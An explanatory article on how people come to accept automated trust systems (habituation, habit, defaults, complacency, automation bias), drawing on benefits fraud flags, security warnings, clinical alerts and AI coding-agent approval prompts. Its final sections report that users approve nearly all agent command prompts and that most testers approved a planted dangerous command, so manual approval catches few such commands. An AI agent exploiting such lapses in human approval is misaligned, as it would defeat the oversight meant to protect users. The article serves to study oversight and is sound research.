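# Habituation, Defaults and Automation Bias: How People Come to Accept Automated Trust Systems

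## Automated trust systems, reliance and what counts as a bias

An automated trust system assesses or signals whether people can rely on a person, message, transaction, reading or action. Examples include fraud flags, credit scores, identity checks, browser security warnings, diagnostic aids and the approval prompts of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Researchers use five main notions to explain why people go along with such systems, often more readily over time: habituation, habit, default acceptance, complacency and automation bias. In everyday talk, people blur the five, usually as a criticism. But going along with a machine may be a mistake, a sensible way to save effort or someone's only option, and these can look the same to an observer.

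### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score every claim and flag some as suspect. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim and either clears it or confirms the flag, which stops the payment while the office investigates. The claimant finds out by letter. The caseworker is the operator, a person who works with the system's output and can, at least formally, check or overrule it. The claimant is a citizen, which here means someone whom the system judges or who encounters its signals in daily life, usually without access to its workings.

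Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has tried or used similar methods. It matches claimants' records against those of other public bodies, scores claims with machine-learning models, and sends the flagged ones to at least one caseworker. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch stated that two out of three "high risk" housing benefit cases reviewed in a pilot involved a wrong payment, compared with one in three after three years of regular use. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation.

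Cases from a different part of the benefits system show what a flag can mean for a claimant. In *Risky business*, Stevens reports a parliamentary debate of January 2022 in which the MP Kate Osamor described 29 constituents whose universal credit payments had stopped on suspicion of fraud, with little explanation. The longest suspension had lasted eleven months.

A benefits office is a high-stakes information environment, where errors have serious consequences and the people relying on the information cannot easily check it. The claimant cannot inspect the score, and though the caseworker can open the file, it may not contain the facts needed to decide the case, and the caseworker has other files to review.

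### Trust, reliance and compliance

The caseworker might confirm nearly every flag without trusting the software, because trust is an attitude and confirming a flag is an action. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. In the review's model, which is borrowed from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence, and it means acting on the assumption that the system works, whatever one believes or feels about it.

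Reliance on automation depends on more than trust. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill. A caseworker with a long queue may confirm flags that she privately doubts, while a colleague who thinks highly of the software may still open every file because the office rules require it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to which caseworkers will check the flags.

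Reliance also has two sides, because people get information from a flagging system even when it raises no flag. Meyer distinguished the two responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as an alert directs, as when someone in the office confirms a flag. The other response is holding back from action as long as no alert comes, as when someone in the office pays unflagged claims without checking them. Meyer calls this second response "reliance", which is narrower than the sense defined above, so "reliance on silence" is a less ambiguous name.

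Compliance with an alert should depend on the system's positive predictive value, the probability that something is wrong when the system raises an alert. Reliance on its silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the probability that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert. A system can have a high value for one and a low value for the other. For example, software that flags half of all claims will let few bad ones through, so the absence of a flag is strong evidence that a claim is sound, but a flag is only weak evidence that it is bad.

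People do not keep reliance and compliance entirely separate. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, a tasks standing in for luggage screening. In some blocks of trials, a red or green cue announced "threat" or "no threat" before each image. In others the students worked unaided, which gave a baseline for how readily each of them declared a threat. Raising the green cue's accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent made no detectable difference to compliance with the red cue. But the red cue's accuracy did affect reliance on the green one. When the red cue was right only 75 per cent of the time, the students showed no sign of relying on the green cue, even though it was right 90 per cent of the time. A benefits office is very different from this experiment, but a run of false flags there might lead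 caseworkers to doubt the unflagged claims as well.

### Matching trust to the machine

Lee and See argue that trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that it changes by a fair amount when capability does, and be specific, meaning that it attaches to the right function at the right time. A caseworker might rightly trust the software to spot a duplicate claim but not to judge whether a couple live together.

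Mismatches show up in behaviour, which is usually described in terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms.

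Their last term, abuse, applies to designers and managers rather than the operator. It means that designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Suppose an office buys flagging software, doubles the caseload because of it, and keeps a human signature at the end only as a formality. A caseworker who then confirms flags without reading them is misusing the software, but the office has also abused automation by setting up her job this way, which a study of her clicks alone would not show.

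### Trust that has stopped asking

Much trust does not involve the monitoring and adjustment that calibration suggests. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists in an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that the thing will perform, and also to turn aside questions about that acceptance. Strong enough evidence can still overcome this attitude, but ordinary doubts do not prompt the person to reconsider.

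Such trust can attach to objects. Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, hold that people merely rely on objects and can trust only other agents, because only agents can betray. Nguyen replies with the examples of climbers who trust a rope and earthquake survivors who feel betrayed by the ground. The survivors still rely on the ground as much as before, because they have nowhere else to stand, but they can no longer stop thinking about it. Nguyen attributes the sense of betrayal to having made the object part of one's own functioning, much like one's memory or hands. A rival reading, which Nguyen takes from Sanford Goldberg, is that anger at a failed device is really anger at its makers. Nguyen answers that even the makers of some trusted systems no longer fully understand them, and that a climber wondering about an old rope is wondering about the rope itself, not the manufacturer's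 intentions. Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) also extends a basic form of trust to objects and surroundings, and treats it as a stance that comes before justified belief.

The account can be useful even if its talk of betrayal is metaphorical, because it describes something the calibration model leaves out. Nguyen's example of an online calendar covers both of Meyer's responses, since its owner treats an alert as an instruction to go somewhere and the absence of one as proof that there is nowhere to be. The account also allows for reliance without trust. A claimant who needs the money relies on the office and its software but may still question every letter they send.

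Trust as Nguyen describes it is hard to reconcile with calibration as Lee and See describe it. Nguyen regards the unquestioning attitude as a reasonable strategy for people with limited attention, who could not act if they had to re-examine everything they depend on. But someone who sets aside small doubts will also be slow to notice gradual change. If a caseworker came to trust the flags when two in three were right, nothing in particular prompts her to reconsider as the figure falls towards one in three. Her trust may have been well founded when she formed it, but it can become overtrust without any change in her own conduct.

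### What it takes to call it a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm, meaning that the errors lean one way rather than scatter. Whether a behaviour counts as a bias depends on the norm used, and the same behaviour can meet one norm and violate another. Suppose a caseworker confirms every flag without reading the file, the software is right 95 times in 100, and the files contain nothing that would help her catch its errors. She does well by a norm of accuracy but violates, in every case, a rule that each claimant is owed a reading of the file.

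For decisions under uncertainty a natural norm is expected value, and a little arithmetic shows what it demands. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *H* the harm of stopping a legitimate payment and *L* the loss from leaving a wrong one alone. If the caseworker has nothing to go on but the flag, confirming it is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, when

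*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If a wrongful stop and a wrong payment left standing are equally bad, the threshold for confirming a flag is a one-half chance that it is correct. In the pilot, two in three flags were correct, so confirming every flag would have been defensible as long as a wrongful stop was less than twice as bad as a wrong payment left standing. If only one in three were correct, a wrongful stop would have to be less than half as bad, which is hard to maintain when it means months without income. Opening a review does much less harm than stopping a payment, so a flag may justify a review but not a stop. Where the caseworker can investigate further, the norm also has to account for the time and effort this takes.

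The value of *p* can change a lot while the software stays the same. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment in which the alarm always caught 80 per cent of faults and went off wrongly in 40 per cent of sound cases. At those rates, software checking 1,000 claims of which 50 were bad would flag 40 bad claims and 380 good ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. If 800 of the claims were bad, it would flag 640 bad claims and 80 good ones, and almost nine flags in ten would be right.

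Wiczorek and Manzey built five versions of a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Their 56 participants could not check an alarm against anything else, and they gained as many points for a right response as they lost for a wrong one. In the two most reliable conditions, they responded to over 90 per cent of alarms. This is close to the best policy when the stakes are equal and checking is impossible, so the high response rate alone does not show blind obedience. Participants responded more often when they perceived the alarms as more reliable, and their stated trust did not explain this relationship. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that rational consideration guided the behaviour.

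That seems right for the reliable alarms and too generous for the others. In the less reliable conditions, participants responded at roughly the rate at which they thought the alarms were true. Under the experiment's scoring, someone who believes that 30 per cent of alarms are true should ignore them all, and loses points by responding to 30 per cent of them. Participants therefore departed most clearly from the norm when compliance was low, where someone looking for overreliance would not have thought to check.

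People can also comply too little. In the digit-search experiment, students who had both the image and the cue did worse than they would have done by following the cue alone, so accepting the cue more often would have improved their results.

The caseworker's acceptance rate alone doesn't establish whether she is biased. Two offices might each confirm 97 flags in 100, though 97 of the flags are right in one office and only 33 in the other. Even in the first office, the three rejected flags may have been right. We need to know whether she confirms wrong flags less often than right ones when the file contains enough information to tell them apart. This requires knowing which flags were wrong, which experimenters can arrange. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some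 of them wrong. Participants corrected the errors less often when correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The second finding looks more like bias than the first, because people have a reason to avoid extra effort, but liking AI is no evidence that a particular suggestion is correct.

### Five ways of going along

The five notions differ in what repeats, what weakens and what the person skips. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A caseworker who sees a red banner on her screen all day reacts to it less and less, and she stops reading it. Habit is a learned link between a situation and an action. After enough flagged files, seeing one prompts her to click "confirm" without deliberating as she used to. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It requires no repetition or weakening, so a new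 caseworker can skip choosing on her first file. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, and so missing its failures. It typically develops over a long run of good performance, as the person becomes less watchful. Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It can happen on a single file, and it produces omission errors (missing a problem that the machine did not flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice although better information was available).

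*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Only complacency is defined by reference to a standard. Habituation, habit and defaults can help or harm people depending on what the machine gets right, and a caseworker may be influenced by all three without making a mistake.

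## Habituation: weaker responses to repeated warnings

A caseworker who stops reading the red banner is showing ordinary habituation. Her response weakens as the banner is repeated and recovers, at least partly, after a break from it. If she barely glances at the banner by Friday afternoon, she should look at it a little longer on Monday morning. Neither the decline nor the recovery depends on whether the banner is correct.

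Researchers have agreed for decades on the main characteristics of habituation, but they have not agreed on why it happens. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* describes an early list of nine characteristics, which specialists reviewed forty years later and kept with minor amendments and one addition.

Responses can also fade because of sensory adaptation, in which the sense organ becomes less sensitive, as eyes do in bright light, or because of fatigue, which weakens a person's responses to everything. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, used a standard test to rule these out. They played tones to 24 students, 13 to 15 seconds apart, and measured changes in the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises briefly when something draws a person's attention. The responses shrank over ten identical tones. A tone of a different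 pitch then produced a larger response, so the students could still respond. The original tone, played again, also produced a larger response than it had just before the change. Sensory adaptation and fatigue don't readily explain this effect, called dishabituation. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who ignores the banner at five o'clock is probably tired if she also ignores the telephone and her colleagues, but probably not if she ignores only the banner.

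### Two theories of why the response fades

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes a theory of habituation by the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov. In this theory, the nervous system builds a model of a stimulus from past exposures and compares each new input with it. The closer the match, the more the nervous system inhibits the orienting response, the turning of attention towards something new. If the stimulus changes, it no longer matches the model and attention returns.

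Vance, Jenkins and colleagues base their predictions on this sequence in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the fullest study of habituation to computer warnings. They attribute the sequence to the "dual-process theory" of Philip Groves and Richard Thompson, but that theory involves no stored model and no comparison. In *Habituation* (1970), Groves and Thompson drew on recordings from the spinal cords of cats to propose two processes that develop independently. Repetition weakens the pathway from the particular stimulus to the response, which is habituation proper. The stimulus can also raise the organism's general arousal, which strengthens responses, and this is sensitization. The observed response combines the two effects, so it may rise before it falls.

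Sokolov held that an interruption revives the response to an old stimulus by disturbing habituation itself, while Groves and Thompson's dual-process account holds that it only adds arousal. Steiner and Barry found no significant correlation between the students' rise in arousal and their renewed response to the old tone, and concluded against the dual-process account. But with only 24 students, they could easily have missed a modest link. On both theories, a noticeable change to a warning should bring back some of the lost response, so the dispute has limited importance for warning design.

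A third theory, by Allan Wagner, holds that habituation also depends on the surroundings. Dissegna and colleagues give the example of a sleeper who no longer hears the bedside clock, moves it to another room for a night and lies awake listening to it. In one experiment they review, people who had learned to ignore a distracting flash on a screen showing a countryside scene were distracted by it again the next day when the background was an industrial landscape. Studies of skin conductance found no such effect, so context may not affect every response. Wagner's theory also implies that closely spaced repetitions produce strong short-term habituation, while widely spaced ones produce habituation that lasts. If so, an experimenter who shows people dozens of warnings in an hour may misjudge how someone who sees five a day habituates.

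### Five days in a scanner

Most earlier experiments on security warnings took place in a single sitting, so they could not show whether responses recovered from one day to the next. Vance and colleagues ran their first experiment over a working week. They recruited 16 people, but a scanner fault reduced the sample to 15. Each participant lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

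The participants saw each of 40 different computer warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed between showings. For example, a warning might gain a symbol, turn red, jiggle or zoom into view. The participants also saw pictures of ordinary software, for a total of 260 images a day. Each image was on screen for three seconds, and the participants rated how severe its content was. Twenty of the software pictures were new every day. Responses to these served as a baseline, since tiredness would weaken responses to new pictures as well as old ones.

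Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated within a session, and people looked at fewer points on the image. The average number of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The number recovered overnight by about 0.4 on average, too little to offset the decline. The overnight recovery in brain activity was significant on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

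Changing the warnings slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. In the statistical model of the eye-tracking data, each repetition within a session reduced the number of fixations on an unchanging warning by about 0.31 and on a changing one by about 0.20. Overnight recovery was no stronger for the changing warnings.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that visual processing fell dramatically at the second exposure to a warning, when a viewer can hardly have learned how often the warning is right.

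Still, people may look less at a familiar image simply because they need less time to recognise it. Participants in the scanner kept rating nearly every image, and they rated the warnings as more severe than the software pictures. The scans also do not show why brain activity falls. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists still debate whether local nerve cells become temporarily less responsive or the brain has come to expect the image. Nobody in the scanner had to obey a warning, so the experiment could not show whether reduced attention leads to worse decisions.

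### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues studied that question in a second experiment, on students' own Android phones. They built an app store, told the students that it had no connection with the research team, and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. Four permissions were forbidden: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these before they began, and the instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with such permissions.

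Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be included in the analysis. Of these, 55 saw warnings that always looked the same and 47 saw warnings whose appearance changed. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, far fewer than in the scanner. About a third of the warnings (2,695) listed a forbidden permission, and the researchers counted how often the students followed instructions and refused those apps.

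| Warnings | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance throughout | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

Among students who saw unchanging warnings, each further warning lowered the odds that they would refuse an app by less than 3 per cent. That is hard to notice from one day to the next, but each student saw about seventy warnings, and by the end this group was installing almost half of the apps they had been told to refuse.

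Vance and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that the students may have stopped heeding the warnings because no forbidden app ever harmed them. The researchers answer that neither group was harmed, yet refusals stayed much higher in one than in the other.

Both groups had the same evidence that the apps were harmless, so that evidence cannot by itself explain why they ended 21 points apart. But it could explain the 11-point fall among students with changing warnings, and about as much of the fall among the others. The changing warnings may also have helped for reasons other than novelty, because half of the designs were animated, and animation can make people pause.

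Two other results favour fading attention over a reasoned decision to ignore the warnings. First, students were more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings. This effect was large but uncertain, and it passes the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test. A break provides no new evidence about whether apps are dangerous, so students who had reasoned that they could ignore the warnings should have kept ignoring them. Second, after the three weeks, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. They evidently still disliked the idea of an app deleting their photos, though they may have come to doubt that any app in this store would do it.

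### Missing a change in the message

A person who has stopped reading a warning will also miss new information in it. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked online workers to answer as many copies of a pop-up dialog as they could in five minutes. At first "Yes" was the only possible answer, and a line of text counted the dialogs dismissed. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14 per cent of people with the plain dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared.

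The figure does not measure habituation, because the experiment had no fresh group for comparison. Every participant had seen at least 22 dialogs when the text changed, and 13 per cent of the group with the least practice responded at once. The workers had also been told to be quick, and the line had contained nothing useful until then, so skipping it was sensible. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated the experiment with groups that had seen few dialogs. Greater habituation cut the share who responded to the change to about a third.

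People also seem to get used to bright colours in warnings. In another of the 2013 experiments, people saw what looked like a genuine request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 61 per cent installed it, compared with 39 per cent when the publisher's name was in yellow on black. In the repeated-dialog task, where the same highlighting was there from the start, 15 per cent responded to the new instruction at once, hardly more than with the plain dialog. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Dialogs that made people wait or interact with the text before clicking did much better.

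### Learning the odds

So far the person who ignores a warning has been failing to take it in. She may instead have taken in a great many warnings and learned that most of them are false. Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks 10,000 card transactions, of which 10 are fraudulent. It flags 90 per cent of the frauds, which is 9, and 1 per cent of the 9,990 honest transactions, which is about 100. The chance that a flag is real is then

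9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 0.08,

or about one in twelve. The filter classifies 99 per cent of all transactions correctly, and yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong, because honest transactions are so much more common than frauds.

An analyst who lets most of these flags pass may have learned that most are false alarms. If she has only the flag to go on, blocking the card minimizes expected harm only if a missed fraud is more than eleven times as bad as a wrongly blocked card. In Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant, participants likewise responded less to alarms they perceived as less reliable.

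But even when the odds of fraud are too low to justify blocking a card, they may justify checking the transaction. A flag raises the probability of fraud from one in a thousand to one in twelve, so the flagged transactions are by far the best place to search. If each check takes five minutes, the analyst can go through all 109 flags in about nine hours and find up to nine frauds, or one per hour. The checks are worthwhile if the average fraud costs the bank and its customers more than an hour of her time does.

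An analyst may also misjudge how often the filter's flags are correct. If correct flags arrive at random, more than a third of analysts will find no fraud among their first twelve flags. An analyst who concludes that the filter is useless and stops checking will never see the evidence that would correct her.

Learned disregard and habituation are not always easy to separate, even in theory. Dissegna and colleagues describe a recent account by Hall and Rodriguez in which a stimulus loses its effect because nothing follows it. Nothing follows a false alarm, but a correct warning may also have no visible consequence. A caseworker who never hears how the investigations end sees no result from either correct or mistaken flags, so on this account she could habituate even to software that is nearly always right.

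People can also tune out a warning before they have learned how accurate it is. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which habituation to everyday notifications carried over to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making security warnings look different from notifications, or having people respond to them differently, reduced the effect. An analyst could therefore pay little attention to a new and accurate fraud alert because it resembles the calendar reminders she dismisses all day.

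### Why clinicians override alerts

Hospitals are a good place to look for both explanations, because their software produces alerts constantly and clinicians override many of them. People in the field usually blame the overrides on "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that the term is poorly defined and separates two mechanisms it might cover. One is cognitive overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work and from the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other is desensitization, which comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

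Overload and desensitization should produce different patterns of behavior. An overloaded doctor should accept more alerts as soon as her workload falls, regardless of how many she has seen before. A desensitized doctor should accept a given alert less often as her exposure to it grows, even on quiet days. If the alerts are poor, a doctor should override the irrelevant ones more than the useful ones, perhaps from the first week. Ancker and colleagues looked for such patterns in electronic records of drug alerts and practice reminders. These records show real decisions, but the researchers did not control who received which alerts, and a busy clinic may well also have more repeated and irrelevant alerts.

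The evidence on the number of alerts has the same problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and had higher override rates, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But nurses who receive more alerts probably also get more repeated and irrelevant ones and have more patients, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these matters. The comparison also relies partly on the nurses' own reports at a single point in time.

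Research on clinicians' objections gives more weight to alert quality. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Large numbers of false alerts, or alerts that required no action, were associated with more interruptions and with staff ignoring alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off or avoided them. Habituation doesn't explain this well, because a nurse who no longer notices an alarm has little reason to disable it.

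The hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained about the alerts' timing and relevance, as well as time pressure and information overload. One described dismissing a prompt about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for another purpose. Some felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them altogether. They seem to have concluded that the alerts were not worth believing. Interviews are bound to favour such explanations, however, because people cannot report alerts they failed to notice.

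In these studies, poor and badly timed alerts seem to weaken responses more than repetition alone does, and a heavy workload makes both effects worse. This ranking is tentative because none of the studies varied repetition while holding the quality of the alerts constant. An override rate alone, like the caseworker's acceptance rate, does not show whether the decisions were good.

### How to tell the explanations apart

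Changing a warning's appearance can help test whether people are paying less attention to it or believing it less. A new appearance should restore attention, but only better accuracy should restore belief.

| What changes | If attention has faded | If belief has faded |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance, same accuracy | She reads the warning again | She notices it and dismisses it as before |
| A few days without warnings | Her response partly recovers | Little changes |
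| Fewer false alarms, same appearance | Little changes at first | She responds more as she learns the new odds |

Vance and colleagues' field experiment covers the first two rows, and its results suggest that attention is part of the cause. Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment is relevant to the third. A direct test would vary both appearance and accuracy, using four groups. Because refusal rates alone can't show whether people missed a warning or doubted it, the test would separately measure whether they had read it, for instance by tracking their eyes or asking what it said, and how likely they thought it was to be true.

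Such a test would also show whether improving the filter works without redesigning the flag, and vice versa. If the bank improves its filter to flag only 0.1 per cent of honest transactions instead of 1 per cent, there will be about 10 false flags alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly half of all flags will be right. But an analyst who is used to dismissing flags on sight may not notice for a long time. If the bank redesigns the flag and leaves the filter alone, she will probably start reading flags again, and will find that eleven in twelve are still false.

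## Habit: approving by routine

The caseworker who no longer reads the red banner still clicks "confirm" when a flagged file opens. Habituation explains why she stopped reading the banner, but it doesn't explain the click, which is a habit that repetition strengthens. The same hundred files can therefore weaken her response to the warning and strengthen her tendency to confirm.

Psychologists disagree about how to define a habit. *Making & Breaking Interface Habits* quotes an older definition by Verplanken and Aarts, "learned sequences of acts that have become automatic responses to specific cues". It prefers a later one by Gardner, who defines habit as the process by which a cue triggers an impulse to act, whether or not the act follows. Gardner's definition separates the behaviour from its cause, which a log of clicks cannot do. A caseworker who reads every file before confirming every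 flag would appear in the log to have a habit, but may not have one. Another who feels her hand move towards "confirm", then stops and opens the file, has a habit that would not show up in the log.

### How a habit forms and outlasts its reasons

Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed 96 volunteers for twelve weeks. Each chose something to eat, drink or do once a day after the same cue, such as drinking water with lunch, and regularly rated how automatic it had become. Where the ratings followed a smooth curve, automaticity after *t* days was roughly

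*A*(*t*) = *a* − *b* × exp(−*ct*),

where *a* is the level at which it settles, *b* is the distance from the starting point to that level, and *c* is the speed of learning. Each day closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the early repetitions add the most. The median time to reach 95 per cent of the final level was 66 days. Individual times ran from 18 to 254 days, the longest of them projections beyond the end of the study. On this curve, someone who starts from zero and needs 66 days is halfway there after about 15.

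Missing a single day made little difference to the volunteers' progress. So a quiet weekend should do little to weaken the caseworker's habit of clicking in response to the file, even though it partly restores their attention to the banner.

The 66-day figure does not apply directly to software. The volunteers acted once a day and wanted to form the habit. A developer may answer 66 prompts in a morning, and we can't tell from the study whether the number of repetitions or the number of days matters more.

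Habits can also outlast the reasons for them. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People with a weak popcorn habit ate less of the stale popcorn, but people with a strong habit ate about as much of it as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. People with a strong habit did eat less of the stale popcorn when they were in a meeting room, away from the usual cues, or when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

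This suggests that a better test for habit than the approval rate is to change the action's results, keep the situation the same, and see whether the person keeps doing it. A caseworker who confirms flags because two in three are right should confirm fewer once she learns that only one in three now is. If she keeps confirming them at her usual screen, but not when she gets the same files on paper, habit is the better explanation.

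### A click learned elsewhere

If any box with legal text and an accept button can trigger the habit of clicking, people should also click through boxes they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested this in *Trained to accept?* by showing twelve versions of a typical consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long terms that people click through to install software.

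Polite requests, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made consent less likely. Experiments in social psychology had suggested that politeness would make it more likely. Böhme and Köpsell infer that politeness did persuade some users, but that a stronger effect, from users handling the request quickly and without reflection, masked this. They used response times and visits to the online help to gauge how much thought users had given the request.

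The experiment had a very large sample of real users, but it varied the look of the dialog, not the users' past, so the claim that earlier licence agreements "trained" people is an inference. Users might instead accept a dialog that looks like a licence agreement because they assume that refusing would prevent them from using the software, as it usually does with such agreements. They might do so even the first time they see one. Labels that stress a voluntary decision remove this assumption, so their effect fits both explanations. A cleaner test would compare people with long and short histories of clicking through licences, using a dialog that states plainly that refusing has no negative consequences.

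People also consent to things they have not understood when the request is new to them. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) had 293 parents evaluate a children's learning app and take a quiz on its privacy policy. In the versions that did not require a pass, 97.3 per cent of the parents who failed the quiz consented anyway. They can hardly have formed a habit with that app, but they may have brought one from elsewhere or seen little reason to refuse in an experiment.

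### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents have made consent dialogs frequent rather than occasional. These agents edit files and run commands on the developer's computer, and many ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's agent, accept 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. The difference may reflect a change in who was using the product, so it is weak evidence that people became less careful.

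A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users review requests carelessly. If one request in 200 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent. The approval rate also excludes requests that users no longer see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

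Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of command prompts, so they are clearly still able to refuse. Plans probably come up less often than command prompts, which gives a habit less chance to form. But a developer can also reject a sound plan because she prefers another, so some of the gap would exist even if users were perfectly attentive.

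More telling evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, while the rest of the situation stayed the same. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

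A growing habit could explain why the share of testers who caught the command fell from 17 to 5 per cent, but so could fading attention to the text. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start, unless the command's timing was random. The decline explains few of the failures. If the rate had stayed at 17 per cent, about 180 testers would have caught the command instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it.

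Practice during the session therefore cannot explain most of the misses. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving. They were also working in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, and some may have read the command without recognising the danger. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The results are strong evidence that this kind of manual approval stops few dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that habit is the reason.

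### Fading attention, or a different way of watching

Experienced users often stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

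People may switch off approval prompts because they have tired of them and come to approve them by routine. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stepping in less often is reasonable if the work has improved, although the success rate relies on the agent's own model to classify which tasks succeeded.

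The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she corrects the agent less often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start on manual approval. People who dislike the agent also tend to leave before their 750th session.

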